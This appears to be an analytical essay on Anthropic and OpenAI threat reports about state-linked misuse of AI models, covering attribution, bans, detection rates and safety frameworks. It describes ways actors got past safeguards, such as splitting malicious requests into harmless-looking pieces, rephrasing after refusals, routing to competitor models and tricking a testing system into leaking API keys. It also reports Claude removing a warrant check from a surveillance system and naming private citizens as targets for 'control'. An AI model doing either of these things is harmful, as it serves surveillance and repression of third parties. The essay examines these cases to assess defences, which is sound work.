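Anthropic's other Russian cases include two influence operations, which it links to the state more firmly. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user ran the daily output of a radio station, wrote pro-Russian scripts and forged government documents. Anthropic called this a "Russian state-directed covert operation" and tied the user to a propaganda organisation that reportedly came under SVR control in 2023. Anthropic began investigating after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks Russian mercenaries. In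 the other operation, four users prepared material for Russian state media, including Sputnik and RT. Anthropic had high confidence that their work reached these outlets and matched some of Claude's text to published posts.

In a third Russian case, an employee of a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find ways of buying European goods through China and Hong Kong, probably for customers in the Russian government and defence industry. The user cited contracts or orders from such customers for some of the purchases, but Anthropic could not confirm whether the final customers for the rest had any such ties.

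OpenAI attributes its Russian influence cases more cautiously, mostly describing where the users seemed to be. In June 2025, it banned accounts that "appeared to originate from Russia" and produced German-language posts about Germany's 2025 election, often in support of the far-right AfD party. Its February 2026 report describes two more cases. In "No Bell", a user who was probably in Russia wrote articles attacking the West for African news sites. Many appeared under the name of a Norwegian-trained academic who does not seem to exist. In "Fish Food", users wrote posts for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and for other accounts with no declared connection to it. The main user also drafted plans for election interference in Africa, with a budget of up to $600,000 a year for the largest project. OpenAI found no sign that these plans were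 carried out there.

"Fish Food" also offers rare evidence of how much the AI-written text mattered. One prompt produced seven short posts, and different X accounts published six of them. The most viewed post, with more than 150,000 views, was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed, with 57 views, by an account with 827. So an operation's audience probably depends more on the accounts it controls than on the model that writes for it.

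### Iran

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes two cases, GTG-30004 and GTG-30005, that combine intelligence work with software development. Anthropic calls the actors in both cases "Iran-nexus", which ties them to Iran without specifying an institution. Both cases fall within the report's period, December 2025 to August 2026.

GTG-30004 used Claude to build a system that started from an existing list of targets and collected public information to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, including government staff. In separate sessions in Persian, the actor modified a tool for stealing passwords and tried to make its malware harder to recognise. Anthropic did not report whether the actor used the profiles or the malware against anyone.

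GTG-30005 used Claude to help compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces in the region. The handbooks drew on ship and aircraft transponder data, satellite images and the names of US personnel in photograph captions. The actor also collected known security flaws in equipment used on ships. All of this information was public, but gathering it into one handbook takes time and makes it more useful. Anthropic banned the account and passed intelligence to government authorities. It did not say whether anyone had acted on the handbooks.

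The best evidence of a government connection in GTG-30005 is the actor's other work. The same account developed software for Iranian state systems, including parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with mobile phone tracking. This makes it less likely that the actor was a lone enthusiast, but it does not identify who ordered the naval research, because a contractor might do both kinds of work.

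In a third Iranian case, Anthropic had high confidence that two units behind 16 banned accounts belonged to, or worked with, Iran's paramilitary and domestic security forces. Both units connected their tools to the same case-management system, which held people's national identity numbers, beliefs and criminal records. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. The unit also used Claude to analyse more than 155,000 tweets and identify 39 opposition accounts.

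The users of three other accounts planned propaganda for named Iranian state institutions. They hid their location with VPNs but repeatedly mentioned their employers and jobs in conversation, and public sources confirmed some of their roles. OpenAI's only Iranian case in these reports is the June 2025 return of STORM-2035, an influence operation the company described as potentially linked to Iran.

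### North Korea

There is much less evidence about North Korean operations. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that seemed to belong to several schemes for getting remote technology jobs under false identities. The users automated writing résumés for particular vacancies and used ChatGPT to help with coding tests and interview questions. They also researched how to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country, and how to recruit Americans to receive the laptops and keep them running. OpenAI could not assess how many of the applications had succeeded.

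OpenAI also could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. It wrote that their behaviour was "consistent with" schemes that others had publicly connected to North Korea, and cited research by Google and a US indictment of fourteen North Koreans as examples of such attributions. Some of the banned users may also have been hired helpers, and there were signs of operators in Africa. Linking the accounts to the North Korean state therefore requires showing that they belonged to the known schemes and that those schemes serve the government. Outside investigators have supported the second claim, but OpenAI's evidence for the first was a resemblance in methods.

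OpenAI described similar users in February 2025, but its February and June 2026 reports contain no North Korean cases, and neither does Anthropic's September 2026 report. This may be because North Korean operators prefer other models or hide better, or because the companies found other cases more interesting.

### Biological research

Anthropic's September 2026 report also includes five cases of biological research, which are the closest to the harms that safety frameworks were written to prevent. Anthropic chose these cases because the work could help a weapons program as well as medicine, but it did not claim that any of the researchers meant harm. It withheld the names of the countries, the institutions and most of the agents involved.

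In the first case, a user asked for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests. In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, using only Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on stronger ones block such work. In the third case, Claude took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, at a laboratory associated with a state. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins in publicly supported national programs, and one asked Claude to keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports.

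Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions". It found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science. State-supported scientists therefore use Claude, including for some work that could be dangerous. But state support doesn't show that research is part of a weapons program. Because Anthropic names no countries, outsiders also cannot check its judgement of which institutions are adversarial.

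### How the companies attribute operations

The companies have no common scale for attribution, and similar phrases can mean quite different things. When OpenAI writes that an account "likely originated" in Russia, it is describing a location. The user of "No Bell" took instructions from a manager, but OpenAI did not identify the manager's employer. The strength of "linked to" depends on whom or what the account is linked to. OpenAI linked one account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, which is fairly specific but leaves open whether the person was acting under orders.

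"Consistent with" means that the activity fits a known pattern, which is stronger evidence of a state link when the pattern is unusual. Many fraudsters could apply for remote jobs with an invented résumé, but few groups would hijack hotel Wi-Fi to reach Ukrainian officials and drone makers. The match is therefore better evidence of a Russian link in GTG-20006 than of a North Korean link in OpenAI's case.

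Anthropic sometimes gives a level of confidence, but it may apply to only part of an attribution. In the case of the Uyghurs in Syria, Anthropic stated without qualification that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government. Its "low confidence" applied only to whether the user was a contractor for state security or part of it. Anthropic gives no confidence level in most of its cyber cases, including the two Iranian ones.

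Both companies rely on much the same kinds of evidence:

- Language and working hours. OpenAI placed "Silver Lining Playbook" in mainland China partly because the users claimed to be in Hong Kong but wrote in the simplified characters common on the mainland.
- Technical infrastructure, as with the two Panda groups.
- Statements by the users. One user in "Sneer Review" claimed to work for China's Propaganda Department, which OpenAI could not verify.
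- Matches with activity elsewhere, such as posts that repeat a model's text word for word.
- Tips from outside. Meta's leads set off OpenAI's investigations of "Uncle Spam" and "No Bell".

Users' own statements are probably the most valuable of these, since an official who asks a chatbot to tidy up an internal report has little reason to lie about their employer. But only the company can see the conversation. Others can more easily check matches with material found elsewhere, which is one reason influence operations are better documented than intrusions. Anyone can look for a published hashtag or a fake news site, but the traces of an intrusion are on the victim's computers.

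Developers also differ in how much detail they publish. Martin said Anthropic's September report analyzed several campaigns in more depth than similar reporting from OpenAI and included indicators that security teams can use. This is fair for the cyber cases, where Anthropic listed the names of GTG-20006's malware and clearly improved on the GTG-1002 report. It is less fair to OpenAI's influence cases, which include screenshots, account names and view counts. Martin also noted that Anthropic gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects. Google also publishes threat reports, but the Google tracker from earlier in 2026 that Anthropic mentions concerns distillation.

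The table groups the cases by their main harm. It includes some that the companies tie only to a country. Two cases, both reported by Anthropic, come from outside the four countries discussed here: a surveillance platform built for Mali's intelligence service, and an influence operation that Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. None of the 31 cases in the first six rows concerns chemical or biological weapons. The five biological cases have their own row because Anthropic described research with possible weapons uses but did not claim to have found a weapons program.

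| Main harm | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion and malware | 4 | China: GTG-1002, Keyhole and Vixen Panda. Russia: GTG-20006. Iran: GTG-30004 |
| Conventional weapons and military intelligence | 5 | China: air-defence targeting, anti-torpedo system, microwave weapons. Russia: procurement. Iran: GTG-30005 |
| Surveillance and repression | 6 | China: Uyghurs in Syria, religious groups, dissidents, briefings for officials. Iran: two security units. Mali: phone interception |
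| Approaches to possible informants | 2 | China: VAGue Focus, Silver Lining Playbook |
| Influence operations | 13 | China: Sneer Review, Uncle Spam, cyber special operations, data centres, tariffs. Russia: German election, No Bell, Fish Food, Central African radio, state media. Iran: propaganda institutions, STORM-2035. United Arab Emirates: one case |
| Deceptive job applications | 1 | Possibly North Korea |
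| Biological research with possible weapons uses | 5 | Countries withheld; two of the five concern venoms or toxins |

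## What disruption is and how it differs from protection

Almost every case in the threat reports ends with the company stating that it disrupted the operation. A company can disrupt an operation that has already stolen what it was after, so disruption does not necessarily mean that the attack failed. In the weapons section of its September 2026 report, Anthropic explains that it disrupted the operation by banning every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". Accounts that it could not link may have stayed open. "The whole operation" must also mean only the part that depended on Claude, because banning accounts does not stop the work in a rocket workshop.

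### The steps of a disruption

The companies work in roughly the same order each time.

1. A signal draws the company's attention. In May 2026, the chikungunya grant application set off one of Anthropic's biological classifiers, and the company began to investigate. Signals also come from outside. Anthropic found an influence operation in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform.
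2. Investigators look at what else the users have been doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts promoting a supposed expert community in Israel. It led to a much larger Russian operation, with a website of copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia.
3. They link the accounts that belong together, for instance because the accounts share infrastructure. This can bring in a good deal of harmless activity. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones, and eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work.
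4. The company bans the accounts.
5. It writes new detection rules based on how the group behaved. Anthropic did this after banning a producer of fake news in Bangladesh who had rotated through 29 accounts, because it expected the activity to resume.
6. It notifies others. After a series of thefts by suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters, Anthropic contacted victims, governments and other companies.

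### When the attempt fails

Protection means that someone who asks a model for help in causing harm does not get it, or gets too little to matter. The Frontier Model Forum puts protection and disruption in one category, "detection and intervention", which includes blocking an answer, ending a session, asking a person to review it, and calling the police. The grouping makes sense for engineers because one detector can trigger any of these responses, but only a block is certain to come before the user has received the help.

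Anthropic reports one clear example of protection against a determined opponent. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. More often, a safeguard stops one act while the operation continues. In the Central African radio case, the user wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would go after them. Claude refused, and the user turned to claims from anonymous sources instead.

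An actor refused by one company's model can also turn to another company's. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it, and Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) notes that the wider operation also used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

Disruption can prevent harm too, if it comes early enough. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The system was still being piloted, and the company found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets. Developers have similar chances to stop influence operations early, because they may see the material before anyone publishes it. By contrast, the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had already copied its victims' mailboxes when Anthropic stepped in.

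Two cases from October 2026 show how late a ban can come. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes "Dark Clark", a Russian operation that ran a sham research centre in Latin America, and "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation that invented journalists. According to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, OpenAI placed the Russian operation in Category 5 on the six-category Breakout Scale, the highest rating it has given any operation it has disrupted. The company believes the operation fed public tension between Ukraine and Poland in one instance.

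The Iranian operation's seven false journalists had been publishing since July 2025. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that they published almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Banning the accounts did not remove those articles. An earlier ban might not have prevented all of them, since OpenAI's models did not write everything the two operations placed in the press.

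### What four bans left behind

In each of the next four cases, something important survived after the company banned the accounts. Only the Malian case clearly involves a government customer, but a state agency would have at least as many ways to continue after a ban as the people in these cases did.

GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen, was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Anthropic does not say whom the group worked for. Its members used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write the programs that steer and stabilise a weapon in flight. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

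Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but some got through, partly because the group hid its purpose and divided the work. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group was using Claude again to try to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. But by the time of the ban, the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline and needs neither Claude nor commercial engineering software, so it could keep using the toolkit after losing Claude's help with programming.

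GTG-30006, an Iranian actor whom Anthropic does not tie to any state body, built spyware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Some of the pages were disguised as tools for getting around censorship, so the likely victims were people trying to escape the state's controls. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were openly malicious. The safeguards were less effective when the actor split the work into harmless-looking pieces, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as a known weakness of filters built from language models.

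Even without splitting, a 90% refusal rate protects less than it seems. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − 0.9^k, which passes 50% at seven attempts and 90% at 22. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that refuses a request will probably refuse a close copy of it, and a run of refusals may alert investigators. Still, the actor got a working set of surveillance tools, including a program that recorded what people typed in Telegram. Anthropic saw Claude used to build and test these tools, but did not see it used in live attacks.

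Lakana 360 is the clearest example of the limits of a ban. Anthropic believes that one consultant in Bamako built the system for Mali's state intelligence service, with Claude doing most of the engineering. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks and can write an intelligence file on any phone number. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the step that required a warrant. The system runs on the intelligence service's own computers with locally installed AI models, so banning the consultant ended the design work but did not affect the system already in use. The ban may slow repairs and new features, although another coding model could probably do that work. To protect Malians, Claude would have had to refuse while the consultant was still writing the software.

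The fourth case is a Russian influence operation called "Stop News", which OpenAI exposed in October 2024. A year later, the company reported that it had banned new accounts from the same operation, which was apparently run by a marketing company. The operators were still filling websites that posed as African and British news outlets. They now made fewer images and more text, and used ChatGPT to write scripts for short videos that they seem to have produced with other companies' tools.

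Few people saw the results. In August 2025, the main Africa-focused X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. One TikTok video did reach 63,300 views. OpenAI lowered the operation's rating from Category 3 to Category 2 because French investigators and other researchers had shown that its supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. The new rating corrected an earlier overestimate, so it is not evidence that the first ban shrank the audience.

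### What a count of disruptions measures

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Someone could read that number as a sign of safety, because the company catches so many, or as a sign of danger, because there are so many to catch. It supports neither conclusion. Suppose that N operations use a company's models and that the company detects a share d of them. The number it finds is then

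n = N × d

If a company reports ten disruptions, it may have found 83% of 12 operations, or 5% of 200 and missed the other 190. If it reports 20 the following year, the number of operations may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. If the count falls, stronger filters may have driven attackers away, or the company may have stopped looking.

The detection rate also differs between operations. A careless user who mentions an employer is easier to find than a disciplined one who keeps each request innocuous, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless users. And the formula counts a failed propaganda site and a national wiretapping system as one operation each.

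The detection rate, d, can be roughly estimated from operations that outsiders discover. If other investigators uncovered 20 operations on a company's models, and the company had already found five of them, its detection rate would be about 25%, provided that those 20 were typical. Neither company gives such a comparison in these reports. Anthropic's rate is below 100%, since the company needed tips to find the operations in Kenya and the Central African Republic.

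The companies do publish some totals. OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. That ratio requires an estimate of all scamming on the service, and OpenAI did not explain how it made one. It gave no similar figure for state-linked operations, and its account of Chinese government users drew on only "a selection" of its bans. Anthropic gives detailed numbers for single campaigns, such as the 151 million exchanges with Claude that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba between May and July 2026. In these reports, neither company states its detection rate, how many banned actors return, or how many users it bans by mistake.

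Developers have good reasons to publish selected cases. A new method is more useful to other defenders than another example of an old one. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers have to share enough for others to defend themselves without giving attackers a roadmap. Publishing names can also harm people, which is why Anthropic withheld those of the scientists in its biological cases. Companies also can't simply look up N.

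Publicity is also a risk for the company. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that some coverage would blame Claude for the misuse without mentioning that the public knew of it only because Anthropic had investigated. Martin quotes him predicting that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone rewards or requires it.

These are strong reasons to withhold names and methods, and perhaps also detection rates for each type of misuse, which would show attackers which types are caught least often. The case for withholding overall figures is weaker. Attackers would learn little from the number of state-linked bans in a year, the typical time between first misuse and ban, or the share of banned groups that came back, but other readers would learn a good deal, especially from the last two.

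### The case for disruption as a safeguard

Filters have to let some harmful work through, and this is the best argument for having investigators as well. The Frontier Model Forum says that a filter sensitive enough to catch more misuse will also refuse more harmless questions. In the Russian procurement case, the user asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and Anthropic says that each request looked mundane. A filter strict enough to stop that user would have stopped many ordinary purchasing managers. An investigator who can read months of activity has a better chance of seeing what the purchases were for. The Forum notes that stored logs reveal patterns that real-time detection misses, though keeping them reduces privacy.

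Supporters of disruption can claim three further benefits: it makes attacks more expensive, produces intelligence, and improves later filters. The evidence for the first is mixed. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform that served the chikungunya researchers, the operator returned within days and was developing the platform under new identities within weeks. Anthropic also banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, which was using Claude's answers to train its own models, but Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. A ban seems to add only a modest expense for actors like these.

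Publicly exposing an operation may disrupt it more than banning its accounts. VIGINUM, a French agency, found that the use of AI-generated images in the "Stop News" operation had "fallen drastically" after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The operators had to change their methods, but they did not give up.

The best evidence that misuse has become harder comes from a filter. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. This protected Fable, but Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to an older Claude model and to a rival American company's best model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

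The record supports the claim about intelligence much better. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation, OpenAI recognised it as the work of an actor that OpenAI had banned a year earlier. Neither company could easily have made that connection alone. The tip about Kenya led directly to a ban from a second company's models. But a ban also stops the company from seeing what the actor is doing. Anthropic learned that the chikungunya research had gone beyond a funding proposal only after the platform's operator had returned. A company that waits before banning may learn more, but the misuse continues in the meantime. Little is known about what governments have done with the intelligence they receive.

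Anthropic says it has used the findings from its weapons cases to improve its safeguards, and it recently introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. It has not published a comparison of the safeguards' performance before and after the improvements. It reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger protections. This could mean that the protections work, that attackers chose models that were easier to misuse, or that Anthropic failed to detect the attackers. Anthropic could test the new classifiers more directly by running the recorded requests from the Yemen case through them and publishing the share they block.

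## Whether the two documents assume the same adversary

The charge of contradiction depends on the premise that a company should assume the same adversaries in every document it writes. Nobody seems to have published the charge in quite this form, so it has to be judged as an argument, not as any critic's position. Part of the premise is plainly right, because a company that told regulators that states were no threat and told journalists that they were everywhere would be misleading somebody. But two statements about adversaries conflict only when they concern the same adversary doing the same thing. A safety framework and a threat report can differ in what the actor attacks, what harm it seeks, how much effort it makes, and whether the company claims it can withstand the actor or reports having acted against it.

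### Four differences that are not contradictions

In Anthropic's case, the most important difference is what the actor attacks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists out-of-scope attackers in its standard for protecting model weights. Anthropic separated theft from misuse again when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, describing its deployment safeguards as a defence against universal jailbreaks relevant to its main threat models, and only its security measures as a defence against non-state threats. This slightly reduces the ambiguity in version 2.2, where a reader could take "non-state adversaries" to limit both the safeguards and the security measures.

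The state-linked groups in the threat reports use Claude through accounts registered with false details or access bought from a reseller. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, the closest case to an attack on a model itself is that of GTG-50020, the criminal group that wanted an unreleased version of Claude. The group tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. It then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days. As far as Anthropic reports, even this group sought access to the model and did not try to steal its weights.

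The two documents also cover different harms. Version 2.2 required deployment safeguards to be robust against attempts to misuse "the capability in question", which for ASL-3 meant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a footnote, Anthropic said it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments, so influence operations fell outside them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also sets a high bar for catastrophe, using the term for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Copying a drone maker's mailbox is a serious crime, but it falls well short of that bar.

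At other companies, the harms covered by the two documents overlap more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks cover advanced cyber capabilities as well as weapons of mass destruction and autonomous behaviour, and several developers added sections on harmful manipulation or other new risks in 2025. OpenAI's framework has a cyber threshold, so a state hacker using ChatGPT could be the kind of user it is about. OpenAI instead avoids the charge because it never named states as out of scope.

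A state's best effort is a poor guide to what it ordinarily does. Version 2.2 excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, for instance by developing a new way to break into its systems, but many of the state-linked users in Anthropic's report were doing office work. In one Chinese case, a single office used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month as part of intelligence work on religious groups, which had once taken many teams of analysts. In another, a user asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

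A company may catch people who spend a few minutes rephrasing a request and still be unable to stop an intelligence service that spends a year trying to get past its safeguards. The effort that matters here is directed at the developer, not the victim. GTG-20006 hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to reach Ukrainian officials, but this shows little about how hard it worked to get past Claude's safeguards.

The remaining difference is the kind of claim each document makes. A developer that says it can withstand an attacker is making a claim about every realistic attempt, including those it never notices, whereas a report of a disruption covers only the attempts the developer found. A developer can decline to make the general claim without predicting that every attack will succeed.

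Anthropic came closer to predicting failure when it introduced version 3.0 of its policy. It said it had recognised that high robustness against misuse by state-level actors, which it envisaged for some of the later capability thresholds, would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve alone. This remark is about misuse, not theft, so it bears more directly on the threat reports than the old list does. It is still compatible with those reports, because a company that can't reliably stop state actors may still catch some of them.

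### Known operations on the grid

The table applies these distinctions to seven operations from Anthropic's threat reports. It does not list the kind of statement, because every entry is a report of action taken. Anthropic's list of excluded attackers was in force only until February 24, 2026, and GTG-1002 is the only one of these operations that certainly took place while it applied. The last column therefore also takes the later versions into account.

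| Operation | Route | Harm | Effort against Anthropic | Did the framework exclude this actor doing this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage | Accounts | Computer intrusion | Split attacks into small tasks and posed as security testers | No. Version 2.2 had no cyber threshold |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Accounts | Computer intrusion, theft of data | Sustained use through custom workflows | No. Outside the weapons and research thresholds |
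| Chinese files on religious groups | Accounts | Surveillance | Routine daily use | No. A matter for the Usage Policy |
| Chinese local police and state security | Accounts | Surveillance and repression | Routine use, with some rephrasing after a refusal | No. A matter for the Usage Policy |
| Iranian propaganda institutions | Accounts | Influence operations | VPNs and foreign phone numbers | No. A matter for the Usage Policy |
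| Two Iranian security units | 16 accounts | Surveillance tools and profiling | Claude refused explicit profiling but not many of the software requests | No. A matter for the Usage Policy |
| Chikungunya research at a military institute | Accounts, through a reseller platform | Biological research with possible weapons uses | Platform built to evade regional blocks | Not by name, but the recommended safety argument concerns individuals and small teams |

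In the first six cases, Anthropic had made no claim about the harm, which is different from excluding the actor. A critic could fairly call the missing claim a gap. In version 2.2, Anthropic added cyber operations to its list of capabilities to watch and gave "orchestrating extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions" as one example, which is fairly close to what GTG-1002 had Claude do four months later. But the gap concerned the harm, and it would have been the same if a criminal gang had run the campaign.

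### Biological research

The biological cases are different because they match the framework in both route and harm. The researchers used accounts, and the possible harm was the kind that the ASL-3 deployment safeguards are meant to prevent.

The difference in effort is smaller in the chikungunya case, where the developers of the platform behind the request put in far more work than a police analyst does on a weekly report. The platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The developers sent their traffic through US infrastructure and used a service that kept no record of its content. They also built a fallback that passed sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

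Anthropic's classifier blocked the chikungunya requests, but the work in the two cases involving venoms and toxins went ahead largely unimpeded, which Anthropic says was "by design". The company built the classifier to keep novices from getting help with known weapons, while the users in those two cases were trained scientists studying novel compounds under state-supported programs.

The two documents still do not contradict each other here, because Anthropic describes the safeguard in much the same way in both. Its lower weapons threshold, CB-1, concerns people with basic technical training and known kinds of weapon. But the charge is strongest here, because a reader who learns from the framework that Anthropic guards against biological misuse would not easily guess that state-supported toxin research could get past the safeguard.

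The higher threshold, CB-2, fits these researchers better because it concerns novel weapons and well-resourced teams. Anthropic appears to recognize the problem in its report. It says that its 2025 models tested well below the point of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give that assurance for current models. It concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users, with checks on the account and the institution. Those checks are aimed at an expert whose purpose is unclear, whereas the classifier was built to stop a novice.

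### Cases that are hard to place

GTG-10007 shows how hard it can be to decide whether an actor is a state. Anthropic describes Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations in what the company calls an espionage operation. Two of them were undergraduates at a university in the same province. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company, Sangfor, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* at one point credits the work to "two Chinese undergraduates", but Anthropic identified two students among several operators.

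The evidence about whom the operators worked for is mixed. Thirteen scheduled AI agents collected public material, including contract notices from US military and government websites, and another program scored and summarised it in the style of an intelligence report. Anthropic says that the collection matched state intelligence priorities, which suggests a government customer. But it also says that all the operators' hands-on hacking targeted victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence team and could equally fit criminals or students building a portfolio. Anthropic did not call the group state-sponsored.

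Whether the group worked for a state makes no difference to how the framework covers their use of Claude. It would have mattered if they had tried to steal Claude's weights while the old list was in force. They would have been out of scope if they worked for a state program and targeted Anthropic specifically, but in scope, as a criminal hacker group, if they worked for themselves. Anthropic would have had to make the awkward claim that its defences held in one case and not the other, although the group's skills and tools were identical.

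The list also assumed that very few private groups could mount such an attack. It excluded only about ten non-state actors. GTG-10007 had Claude examine the software of network devices around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. These may not all be real, and a single flaw is not a complete attack chain, but the group did produce working exploits for several families of devices. If it had no state backing, the wording of version 2.2 would have put it in scope, along with any other students who had the same tools. The security standard would then have become harder to meet even though its text had not changed.

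GTG-27005 raises the question of what counts as state involvement. Anthropic judged that the group was a small team of Russian freelancers, not a state entity. The team was designing a swarm of attack drones, under the names DronDoc and Serafim, in which an onboard model could choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without a human decision. The team trained the recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine and listed Russian systems as friendly. Anthropic could not verify the freelancers' claim that they had funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence and two other national bodies. They also had ties to a university with a research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences.

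Even if the ministry did pay, the team might not be a state actor, because a grant doesn't necessarily put a team under government direction. And the drones would be just as useful to the Russian army if nobody had paid for the software.

Either way, the team was developing conventional weapons through ordinary accounts. The weapons thresholds in version 2.2 did not cover that, and neither do CB-1 and CB-2. In version 3.4, Anthropic mentions weapons development as a field where automated research could be dangerous, but for now it tests for such automation only in AI research. So the framework did not exclude the freelancers, but it did not commit Anthropic to stopping them either. Anthropic could ban them without settling who employed them, because hiding their location and building weapons both broke its rules.

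The distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba is hard to classify as either stealing weights or using an account. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's system added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and the company used the results to train its own Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports the campaign's purpose as an allegation.

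Alibaba obtained no weights, but it wanted nearly what a thief would want: a model with Claude's abilities under its own control. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to such a model. Anthropic says that in its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Distillation is cruder than theft, since the copier needs its own model to train and gets only an imitation. Still, it can partly produce the outcome the security standard exists to prevent, which is a dangerous model in the hands of people who could run it without restrictions.

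Version 2.2 covered this kind of actor but not the route it took. Anthropic had put corporate espionage teams in scope, so the security standard should have stopped Alibaba from stealing the weights if it had broken into Anthropic's network. Neither ASL-3 standard covered distillation, in which a company learns a model's abilities by asking it questions. Version 3.4 is broader because its recommendations concern catastrophic harm through the use of products as well as through theft. They could apply to distillation if it made a catastrophe significantly more likely.

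The Alibaba campaign is not clearly a state case either. Anthropic attributes it to the company with high confidence and names no government sponsor. CyberScoop reports that in the same week the NSA, CISA and the FBI also accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation.

In a related case, a state-linked user probably did not know they were using Claude. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic judges that one of these customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. This customer uploaded surveillance data on a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The customer appears in the same threat report as GTG-20006 but had made no effort to reach Anthropic's model. It is hard to see how both could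 sensibly belong to a single set of adversaries.

### Sophistication as a sign of who is attacking

The framework's categories are also hard to apply if nobody can tell the types of attacker apart. According to CyberScoop, researchers had assumed for decades that skilled operations pointed to a state and crude ones to amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that, for investigators, sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation.

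The best example from Anthropic is GTG-50029, a single French speaker who used stolen API keys to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. With Claude's help, the attacker also developed an exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw and built a search engine for people linked to a political movement. A few years ago, an investigator might well have attributed this work to a team.

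As Riley (2026) notes in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, none of the intrusions in the report relied on a novel technique. Both state and private groups used stolen passwords and phishing, and exploited devices that lacked security updates. This supports Anthropic's claim, because familiar methods reveal little about who is using them.

But Anthropic probably puts the point too strongly. It chose its cases for their novelty, and it does not measure what these actors could have done a year earlier. It also still uses sophistication as a clue. In the Chinese microwave-weapons case, it judged that the actor used "state-grade tradecraft" because of the breadth and sophistication of the research. It could still tie GTG-20006 to Russian espionage, using language, targets and a match with public reporting. So the claim holds for skill alone, but investigators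 usually have other evidence.

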